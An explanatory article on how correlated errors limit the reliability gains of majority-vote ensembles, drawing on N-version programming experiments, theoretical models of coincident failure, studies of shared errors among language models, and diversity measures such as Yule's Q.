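# Does adding models to a voting ensemble make it safer when their errors are correlated?

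## What does a vote among models protect against?

A voting ensemble is a set of models, called members, that answer the same input and combine their answers into one by voting. Under majority voting, the output is the answer that more than half of the members give, so it is still right when one member is wrong, as long as more than half are right. Engineers have used majority voting in hardware since the 1950s, when the Czechoslovak computer SAPO ran circuits in triplicate and took the majority output. Many satellites still use it to guard against failing electronics. Today the members are often trained models, such as image classifiers or language models.

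Suppose a car has three image classifiers that each label the same camera frame "obstacle" or "clear", and the car brakes if at least two of them output "obstacle". A vote failure is an input on which the combined answer is wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the vote fails exactly when two or three classifiers are wrong about the frame. The vote therefore protects against a mistake made by a minority of the classifiers but not against one that most of them share, however accurate each is on average.

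### The arithmetic of independent errors

Suppose each of three classifiers is right on 90% of frames and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the others. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, because there are three ways to pick the pair. The majority vote is wrong in either case, so its probability of error is 0.028. Out of 1,000 frames, a single classifier gets 100 wrong and the vote gets 28 wrong.

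The same counting works for any odd number *n* of members with the same accuracy *p*. One particular pattern of *k* right answers and *n* − *k* wrong ones has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the patterns with *k* right answers, and the majority is right whenever *k* is more than half of *n*. Adding these up gives the accuracy of the vote:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

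Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2000), in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, tabulated the formula for small ensembles:

| Accuracy of each member | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Voting reduces errors proportionally far more when the members are accurate. Voting among three members of accuracy 0.6 cuts the error rate from 40% to about 35%, while voting among three of accuracy 0.9 cuts it from 10% to 2.8%. If each member has error rate *q*, the vote of three has error rate 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is close to 3*q*² when *q* is small. Reducing a small *q* tenfold therefore reduces the vote's error rate about a hundredfold. This squaring is the main appeal of voting for safety work,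 and it comes entirely from multiplying the members' error probabilities.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form: if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

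Adding two classifiers to the car's three shows why accuracy rises. The new pair can change the outcome only where the margin was a single vote, and only if both vote against the original majority. If each classifier has an accuracy of 0.9, the original three are wrong by one vote in 27 of 1,000 frames, and the new pair corrects 81% of these, about 22. The three are right by one vote in 243 frames, and the pair overturns 1% of these, or two to three frames. The net gain of about 19 frames raises accuracy from 0.972 to 0.991. So even under ideal conditions, the larger ensemble gets a few frames wrong that the smaller one got right. Adding only one classifier would not have helped, because four members can tie, and if a coin toss settles the ties, accuracy stays at 0.972.

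When each member is right less than half the time, the theorem reverses, and adding members makes the vote less accurate. If each member is right 40% of the time, right and wrong swap places in the first row of the table, so a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of nine 26.7%. A classifier that is 90% accurate overall may well be only 40% accurate on frames with low sun, and on those frames extra members of the same kind make the car's decision worse.

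### What goes wrong without independence

Independence requires the second classifier, which is wrong on 10% of all frames, to be wrong on 10% of the frames that the first one got wrong as well, and the same must hold for every larger combination of members. Common causes correlate the votes even of people who never influence each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so keeping the members apart does not guarantee independence. Language models, which now work in fixed groups on tasks like fact checking and code review, often err on the same cases, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

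When the members' errors are not independent, their accuracy alone does not determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose three classifiers each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 frames, for a total of 300. If no two mistakes fall on the same frame, the vote never fails. If the classifiers are identical, they are all wrong on the same 100 frames and voting does not help. In the worst case, exactly two classifiers are wrong on each of 150 frames, and the ensemble fails 50% more often than any single member.

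Kuncheva and colleagues enumerated all the ways errors can overlap among three classifiers that each get 6 out of 10 objects right. The accuracy of the vote ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 0.648 if errors were independent. Of the 28 arrangements, 12 beat the independent figure and 5 did worse than a single classifier. These counts can't be used as odds for a real system, because nobody knows how likely each arrangement is in practice. They do show that a vote can be more accurate than under independence if its members avoid each other's mistakes. The danger is correlated errors, where members are wrong on the same inputs more often than independence would produce.

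Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous right one. If three independent classifiers each have an accuracy of 0.9, all three agree on the right answer in 729 frames out of 1,000 and on the wrong answer in one, so unanimity is very good evidence. Three identical classifiers with the same accuracy agree on every frame and are wrong on 100 of them.

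### Missed dangers and false alarms

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. A classifier can miss a danger, by outputting "clear" with a pedestrian ahead, or raise a false alarm, by outputting "obstacle" on an empty road. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which models how perception errors lead to failures of automated vehicles, makes the same distinction between underestimating and overestimating risk. It counts an error as relevant to safety only if the error changes the driving decision, by triggering an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. A false alarm in the neighbouring lane may do neither. *The missing link* (2021), which discusses safety arguments for perception software, notes that failing to detect a vehicle can be hazardous when it is close and benign when it is far away.

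False alarms can also cause harm. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from 2029 to 2031 for major carmakers. The standard requires cars to avoid collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests, but in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

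A majority vote can raise accuracy while the car misses more obstacles. Suppose, to invent a case, that 100 frames out of 1,000 contain an obstacle that is hard to see. Each classifier detects it 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 900 clear frames, with independent errors within each group. One classifier alone misses 60 obstacles and raises 45 false alarms, 105 mistakes in all. The binomial formula applies to each group separately, and it gives the vote about 65 missed obstacles and six or seven false alarms, roughly 71 mistakes. Accuracy goes up from 89.5% to 92.9%, and five more obstacles go unseen, because an alarm from a single classifier no longer reaches the brakes. (A car that braked on any single alarm would make the opposite trade.)

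One remedy is to weight each kind of failure by its severity. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigns a weight of 1 to straying from the path, 5 to a near-miss and 25 to a collision. With these weights, a change that removes ten path deviations and adds one collision reduces the number of failures by nine but raises the weighted total by 15. The weights are an engineering judgement, and other weights could reverse the ranking of two systems.

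Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, graded the possible confusions between traffic signs by danger. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car speed, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is fairly harmless because both signs call for care. On about 6,300 test images, a majority vote of three classifiers made about 16 more mistakes than the best classifier alone. Both made 17 severe mistakes, and the vote made 56 minor ones to the best classifier's 27. The vote was therefore no safer than the best classifier, but its lower accuracy did not come from additional severe mistakes.

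An average can also hide rare joint failures. A majority vote among three independent members, each 99% accurate, fails about 3 times in 10,000. If something also makes all three fail together on one input in 1,000, the vote's accuracy drops from 99.97% to 99.87%. Hardly anyone would notice that change in a table of benchmark scores, but the vote fails more than four times as often.

### Better than which alternative?

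Whether a vote helps depends on the alternative. An ensemble may be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. In the binomial formula all members are equally accurate, so the average and the best are the same, but in practice they can be far apart. Someone deciding whether to enlarge an existing ensemble should compare the larger version with the current one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option questions. The models' accuracy averaged about 0.746, the majority vote scored 0.843, and the best model scored 0.905. Voting therefore gains almost ten percentage points, on average, for a user who would otherwise pick one of the 15 models at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is right for a user who knows which model is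 best.

Weak members alone do not explain why the vote was less accurate than the best model. Fifteen independent members with accuracy 0.746 would reach about 0.98 by the formula. With four options they should do even better, because wrong votes can split among three options and let the right answer win without a majority. But on questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

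*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this kind of shortfall by dividing the vote's actual gain over the average member by the gain expected if the members' errors were independent. A rough calculation from the Colombian figures gives a ratio of about 0.4.

A majority vote can be more accurate than its best member even when the members' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same underlying model but with different inputs. Only 24–30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than all three.

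In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) added object detectors one at a time to a simulated car. The combined output kept an object if at least half of the detectors reported it. They scored this output by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system finds and labels objects.

| Detectors | Score of the newest | Average member | Best single member | Vote |
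|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.547 | 0.588 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.553 | 0.588 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.527 | 0.588 | 0.559 |

With two or more detectors, the vote always beats the average member. It beats the best single member with two or four detectors but loses to it with three or five. Adding the third detector lowered the score, even though it was the best of the five. Adding the fourth raised the score, and adding the fifth lowered it again. The voting rule probably explains part of this pattern. It requires votes from at least half the detectors, which means one of two, two of three, two of four or three of five, so the required share rises with the third and fifth detectors and falls with the fourth. Ensembles of three and five both require a true majority, and the larger one scored no better (0.559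 against 0.560).

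## Why do separately built models fail together?

Software engineers relied on independent errors long before anyone had language models vote. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the versions run side by side and vote. The method depends on the conjecture that separately written programs will rarely make errors on the same input. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs in its slat and flap controls, and Swedish State Railways used such pairs for signalling around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test the conjecture statistically, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

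### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove faults that many versions shared. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values each version computed with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted any difference as a failure.

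The versions were reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how many inputs would make two or more versions fail if failures were independent. The prediction is about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

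The larger coincidences are even harder to explain by chance. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together less than once in a million inputs, but they did so 704 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them, although two independent versions with their failure rates would most likely never have failed together.

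Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half involved two or more versions. Four programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. The shared faults all involved versions from both universities, so teaching at a single university doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch the unique faults first and leave the common ones behind.

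Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not really tested N-version programming. They called the programming process casual, the task small and the acceptance tests inadequate, and pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson noted that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. That comparison is weak because the critics may have picked harder test inputs, as Knight and Leveson concede for one of those experiments. A better answer is that the critics had counted identical faults, while a vote depends on whether versions fail on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. The critics had not published a test of independence.

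The reply's strongest point is a replication. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Program size remains an open issue. The 1986 versions were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson said themselves that their result might not extend to other applications. They also did not conclude that voting is useless. Three-version votes failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for the average version, but would have failed on about one if the versions had failed independently.

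Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority output has also failed, because redundancy is meant to keep the service running. The same distinction applies to language models, which can be wrong on the same question but choose different wrong answers.

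### How uneven difficulty correlates errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even when the teams that write them have no contact. Their model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a given development process might produce. Salako and Strigini (2013) restate the argument in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*

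Take one particular input, and let *t* be the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on it. Some inputs are harder than others, so *t* varies from input to input. Two versions drawn independently both fail on this input with probability *t* × *t*. To find how often both fail in use, average *t*² over all the inputs the system will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely the values spread:

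$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

Here *E* stands for the average over inputs. The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So for versions from the same process, independence is the best case on average, and an implausible one. (A particular pair can still do better or worse.)

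Suppose 900 of 1,000 camera frames are easy and 100 are hard because the sun is low. A newly trained classifier is wrong with probability 0.05 on an easy frame and 0.55 on a hard one. On average it gets 45 easy frames and 55 hard ones wrong, for the same 90% accuracy as in the earlier examples. A second classifier, trained separately in the same way, has the same error probabilities. On average it is also wrong on 2.25 of the first one's 45 easy mistakes and 30.25 of its 55 hard ones. Both are therefore wrong on 32.5 frames in 1,000, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. The formula gives the same rate, since 0.1² is 0.01, the variance of *t* is 0.0225, and their sum is 0.0325.

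In this example, the two classifiers' errors are independent on any given frame. They are correlated only when easy and hard frames are pooled, because a mistake by the first classifier means the frame is probably hard, so the second is more likely to be wrong too. A majority vote among three such classifiers would fail on about 64 frames in 1,000, compared with 100 for a single classifier and 28 if the errors were independent across all frames.

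### Can different methods undo the correlation?

The Eckhardt–Lee result assumes that both versions come from the same process and therefore find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If process A fails on an input with probability $t_A$ and process B with probability $t_B$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

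The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the second classifier is accurate in low sun but has trouble with a different 100 frames, for example those with heavy rain, and the error probabilities are the same as before, both classifiers are expected to be wrong on 7.5 frames in 1,000, compared with 10 under independence. In the extreme case, where on every input at least one of the processes never errs, the two never fail together, however often each fails alone.

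Salako and Strigini point out that two development processes will always differ in some way, and that a difference alone is no reason to expect few joint failures. A second development method helps to the extent that it does well on the inputs where the first does badly.

Both models also assume that the teams work in complete isolation, which Salako and Strigini consider unlikely in practice. Teams receive the same corrections to the specification, and a manager may run the same test cases on both versions. These shared influences add a covariance term for each input, so two versions' failures may be correlated even on inputs of equal difficulty. Salako and Strigini argue that isolation also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse application software for the 777 because it judged that strict isolation would impede communication within the development team.

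A shared influence can be worth having if it makes each version much more reliable. Suppose that correcting an error in the specification cuts each version's failure rate from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance that the second fails when the first does from 32.5% to 60%. The versions then fail together on 2.4% of inputs instead of 3.25%, even though their failures are more strongly correlated. A shared influence can also lower the correlation, for instance if a manager lets two teams choose their own algorithms but forbids them to choose the same one.

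### Errors that AI models share

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screening. On a million random inputs, 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

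Failures still overlapped when the model, the agent software or the programming language changed. In 81 of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs tested whether three points fit inside a given circle by computing the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

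Larger surveys have compared language models on exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) used published multiple-choice results for 349 models on a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and 71 on HELM, a Stanford benchmark. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They then used a regression to estimate how this agreement rate changes with the features of the pair.

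| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong choices | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average agreement | 0.423 | 0.600 |
| Effect of same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Effect of same base architecture | +0.076 | not estimated |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

Models from different companies agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance, and sharing a company increases that agreement comparatively little. On HELM, the models' accuracy matters several times as much as whether they share a company. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings were more strongly correlated for more accurate models, while the estimated effect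 of a shared company was small and uncertain.

This agreement rate measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models could rarely fail together and still pick the same option whenever they do. In a vote between two options, only the frequency of joint errors matters, but with four or ten options, it also matters which wrong answers the models pick.

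Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both aspects in one measure, which they call CAPA. It starts from how often two models give the same answer, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.28. Zero means no more agreement than independence would produce. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

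Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy on two question sets, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so a shared developer can't explain the trend. The result agrees with that of Kim and colleagues, but both studies drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Both also predate the current generation of models.

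The evidence on model families is mixed. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight architectural families on questions about images and found that errors were correlated within families. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, depending on the benchmark, these correlated errors made the majority answer wrong even though the best model was right.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how often two models accept the same false claim. The study tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false statements, using a simple classifier, called a probe, to infer from each model's internal activations whether it accepted a statement. The error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families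 and 8.9% across them, and with a second type of probe it was slightly higher across families. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest is the overlap expected from two independent models with the same error rates. Swapping in a model from another family therefore does little to reduce joint errors unless the new model is also accurate.

### Which causes can the evidence tell apart?

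The right remedy depends on why the members fail together, even though the outcome of the vote does not. Better training data won't help if the inputs are ambiguous, and a new architecture won't correct wrong reference answers. Four possible causes come up repeatedly: hard inputs, shared training data, shared design and wrong reference answers.

*Hard inputs* alone could account for much of the correlation. The two classifiers in the low-sun example have an error correlation of 0.25, about the same as the cross-family pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' study, and uneven difficulty is the only cause in that example. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 models estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. Each model answered each of the 529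 questions about 350 times, and they measured each error in powers of ten.

When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around its average for that question. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers by the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, because some questions drew large errors nearly every time. Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern, in which errors are independent on each input but correlated across all inputs, although their model concerns right-or-wrong outcomes. Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their average errors per question had correlations of 0.60–0.69, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the models' general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This is positive covariance between different models, in Littlewood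 and Miller's terms. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families.

Calling an input "hard" does not fully explain why models fail on it together. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, an input's difficulty is the probability that the development process produces a program that fails on it, whatever the reason. Salako and Strigini note that if programmers share blind spots from similar schools and textbooks, these appear in the model as difficult inputs. A misconception that language models learned from similar text would appear the same way. Manrique and colleagues found that their 15 models mostly chose the same wrong option on Colombian law questions. They often attribute this to an attractive wrong answer, but it could be attractive because of the question's wording or because of what the models had read. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations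 do not identify the cause.

Shared training data is a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. A clean test would compare models that differ only in their training data, on the same inputs, and none of the studies here does that. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Shared training data could explain the match, but so could an undisclosed common origin.

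The evidence for *shared design* is better, at least in small models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment in which different kinds of image classifier were trained on the same 2,000 pictures and tested on the same 500, so neither the data nor the inputs could explain differences between pairs. Errors were strongly correlated between two methods built from decision trees, and between two convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other methods. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on one set of financial news, correlations were more widespread, which they attribute to the models' common transformer architecture. That explanation is less certain because the language models had also been pretrained on large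 bodies of text that may overlap.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same underlying models for several tasks, and found that a model that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This shows that quality carries over from the underlying model. But they compared average error rates on different test sets, so we can't tell from this result whether two members of an ensemble fail on the same inputs.

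The effect of sharing a base architecture in Kim and colleagues' regression is similarly ambiguous, because models with the same base architecture may also share training data. Goel and colleagues took a preliminary look at models with the Mamba architecture, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

*Wrong reference answers* create an apparent correlation between models' errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are marked as making the same mistake. This matters most for accurate models. Suppose 2% of a test's reference answers are wrong and competent models answer those questions correctly. Those questions make up one fifteenth of the recorded errors of a model with a 30% recorded error rate. For a model with a 4% rate, they make up half, and another equally accurate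 model shares all of them. Kim, Goel and their colleagues report that similarity rises with accuracy, and mistakes in the key could produce some of that rise.

Several results show that wrong answer keys cannot explain all the shared errors. In the 1986 experiment, a mistake in the reference program would have made every correct version appear to fail at once, but no more than eight of the 27 versions ever did. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their questions and flagged only 5.5% as possibly mislabelled, and removing these had little effect on the shared error. Gorbett and colleagues still found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' text answers on one of their datasets, a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling errors.

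None of these checks covers the questions on which Kim, Goel and their colleagues found similarity rising with accuracy, so the cause of that trend is the least certain. Wrong keys could explain part of it. Another partial explanation could be that strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining mistakes may fall on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main explanation, though they describe that analysis as preliminary.

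## What does the Q-statistic measure?

Gorbett and colleagues reported error correlation and the rate of joint errors for pairs of language models. Both figures describe how far the models' errors overlap, but converting one into the other requires the models' error rates. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten measures of diversity, meaning how much the members of an ensemble differ in the inputs they get wrong. They recommended the Q-statistic, which the statistician George Udny Yule introduced in 1900 as a general measure of association.

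All ten measures are calculated from records of whether each member was right or wrong on each test input. For two members, these records can be summarized as four counts.

### One table, five measures

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label 10,000 inputs. Each is wrong on 100 of them, and both are wrong on the same 10.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,810 ($N_{11}$) | 90 ($N_{10}$) | 9,900 |
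| A wrong | 90 ($N_{01}$) | 10 ($N_{00}$) | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the symbols, 1 stands for right and 0 for wrong, with A's digit before B's. Yule's measure is

$$Q = \frac{N_{11}N_{00} - N_{10}N_{01}}{N_{11}N_{00} + N_{10}N_{01}}$$

Here $N_{11}N_{00}$ is 98,100 and $N_{10}N_{01}$ is 8,100, so *Q* is 90,000 / 106,200, or 0.85.

The two products count pairs of inputs, as R Documentation's *Yule* explains. In each pair, A gets one input right and the other wrong, and so does B. The two classifiers get the same input wrong in 98,100 of these pairs and different inputs wrong in 8,100. *Q* is the share of pairs where they get the same input wrong (92.4%) minus the share where they get different inputs wrong (7.6%).

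*Q* is also a rescaled odds ratio. The odds that B is wrong are 10 to 90 when A is wrong and 90 to 9,810 when A is right. The first odds are about 12.1 times the second, and *Q* equals (12.1 − 1) / (12.1 + 1).

Error correlation has the same numerator as *Q* but a different denominator:

$$\rho = \frac{N_{11}N_{00} - N_{10}N_{01}}{\sqrt{(N_{11}+N_{10})(N_{00}+N_{01})(N_{11}+N_{01})(N_{00}+N_{10})}}$$

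The correlation between A and B is 90,000 / 990,000, or 0.09. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to columns of ones and zeros, which statisticians call the phi coefficient and machine-learning researchers call the Matthews correlation.

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two classifiers is right, here 180 in 10,000, or 1.8%. The double-fault rate *D* is the share on which both are wrong, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Independent classifiers with the same error rates would both be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the inputs, or 1 in 10,000, so *D* is ten times the independent rate.

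Kappa compares how often the classifiers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, with how often they would agree by chance. A and B agree on 98.2% of inputs, and by chance they would agree on 98.02%. Kappa divides the excess by the largest possible excess: (0.982 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.09. It matches the error correlation because A and B have equal error rates. Goel and colleagues' CAPA measure has the same form but also accounts for which answer each model gives.

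| Measure | A and B | If errors were independent | Possible range at these error rates | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 0.85 | 0 | −1 to 1 | lower |
| Error correlation | 0.09 | 0 | −0.01 to 1 | lower |
| Kappa | 0.09 | 0 | −0.01 to 1 | lower |
| Disagreement | 1.8% | 1.98% | 0 to 2% | higher |
| Double-fault rate (*D*) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 to 1% | lower |

A positive *Q* or correlation means that the two models are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and a negative value means less often. *Q* and correlation always have the same sign. Disagreement has no fixed value that indicates independence, and it can change little even when joint errors become much more common. Here, joint errors are ten times as common as under independence, but disagreement falls only from 1.98% to 1.8%.

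None of these measures depends on which wrong answers the members give, unlike the agreement rate that Kim and colleagues used. They chose that rate so that two models would not count as similar merely because both are accurate. (In an appendix they also tried overall agreement, and agreement when at least one model is wrong, with similar results.)

### Averaging over pairs

For ensembles with more than two members, researchers usually calculate *Q* for every pair (45 pairs for ten members) and take the mean. The mean can hide large differences between pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects. They report an average *Q* of −0.16, which is slightly better than independence, but their counts give pairwise values of 0.75, −0.72 and −0.50. The two classifiers in the 0.75 pair make most of their mistakes together.

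### Strongly dependent or nearly independent?

A *Q* of 0.85 suggests that A and B are close to duplicates, while a correlation of 0.09 suggests that their errors are nearly unrelated. Both values come from the same four counts, but *Q* reflects a ratio and the correlation a difference. B is wrong on 10% of the inputs that A gets wrong and on 0.9% of those that A gets right. The odds that B is wrong are therefore twelve times as high when A is wrong, while the probability is nine percentage points higher. When two members have equal error rates, their error correlation is exactly this difference in probability.

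Someone relying on B as a backup for A could cite either figure. B is right on 90 of A's 100 mistakes, which is a good record for a backup. But multiplying the two error rates would predict 99, with one joint failure instead of ten. If joint failures cause accidents, *D* directly gives the rate of joint failures.

Error correlation is never larger than *Q* in absolute value, because the two have the same numerator and error correlation's denominator is at least as large. Multiplying out the first two brackets under the square root gives $N_{11}N_{00} + N_{10}N_{01}$, which is the denominator of *Q*, plus two terms that can't be negative. The same is true of the other two brackets, so the square root of the whole product is at least as large as the denominator of *Q*.

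The gap between *Q* and the correlation widens as errors become rarer. If *Q* is 0.85 and both classifiers are wrong half the time, the correlation is 0.55. It falls to 0.38 at an error rate of 10% and to 0.09 at 1%. At these three error rates, joint errors are 1.6, 4.4 and ten times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. A *Q* of 0.85 is therefore possible whether both classifiers are wrong in 39% of cases or in 0.1%.

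Unequal error rates can also make *Q* larger than the correlation. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, use records of 357 smallpox patients from Leicester in 1892–93. Two of the 199 vaccinated patients died, as did 19 of the 158 unvaccinated. *Q* is 0.86 and the correlation is 0.23, which is close to the classifiers' figures but for a different reason. Far more people were unvaccinated than died, so the correlation would have been only 0.28 even if all 21 deaths had been among the unvaccinated. Pohle and colleagues therefore advise against using the correlation to measure dependence. They recommend *Q* or a lesser-known measure called Cole's coefficient, which gives the overlap beyond what independence would produce as a fraction of the largest excess the two totals allow.

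Cole's coefficient separates the two cases. It is 0.83 for the smallpox data, where the overlap is close to its maximum. For A and B, it is only 0.09, because they share ten mistakes, when independence would give one and the maximum is 100. So a *Q* of about 0.85 can occur whether members share nearly all the mistakes they could or only a tenth of them.

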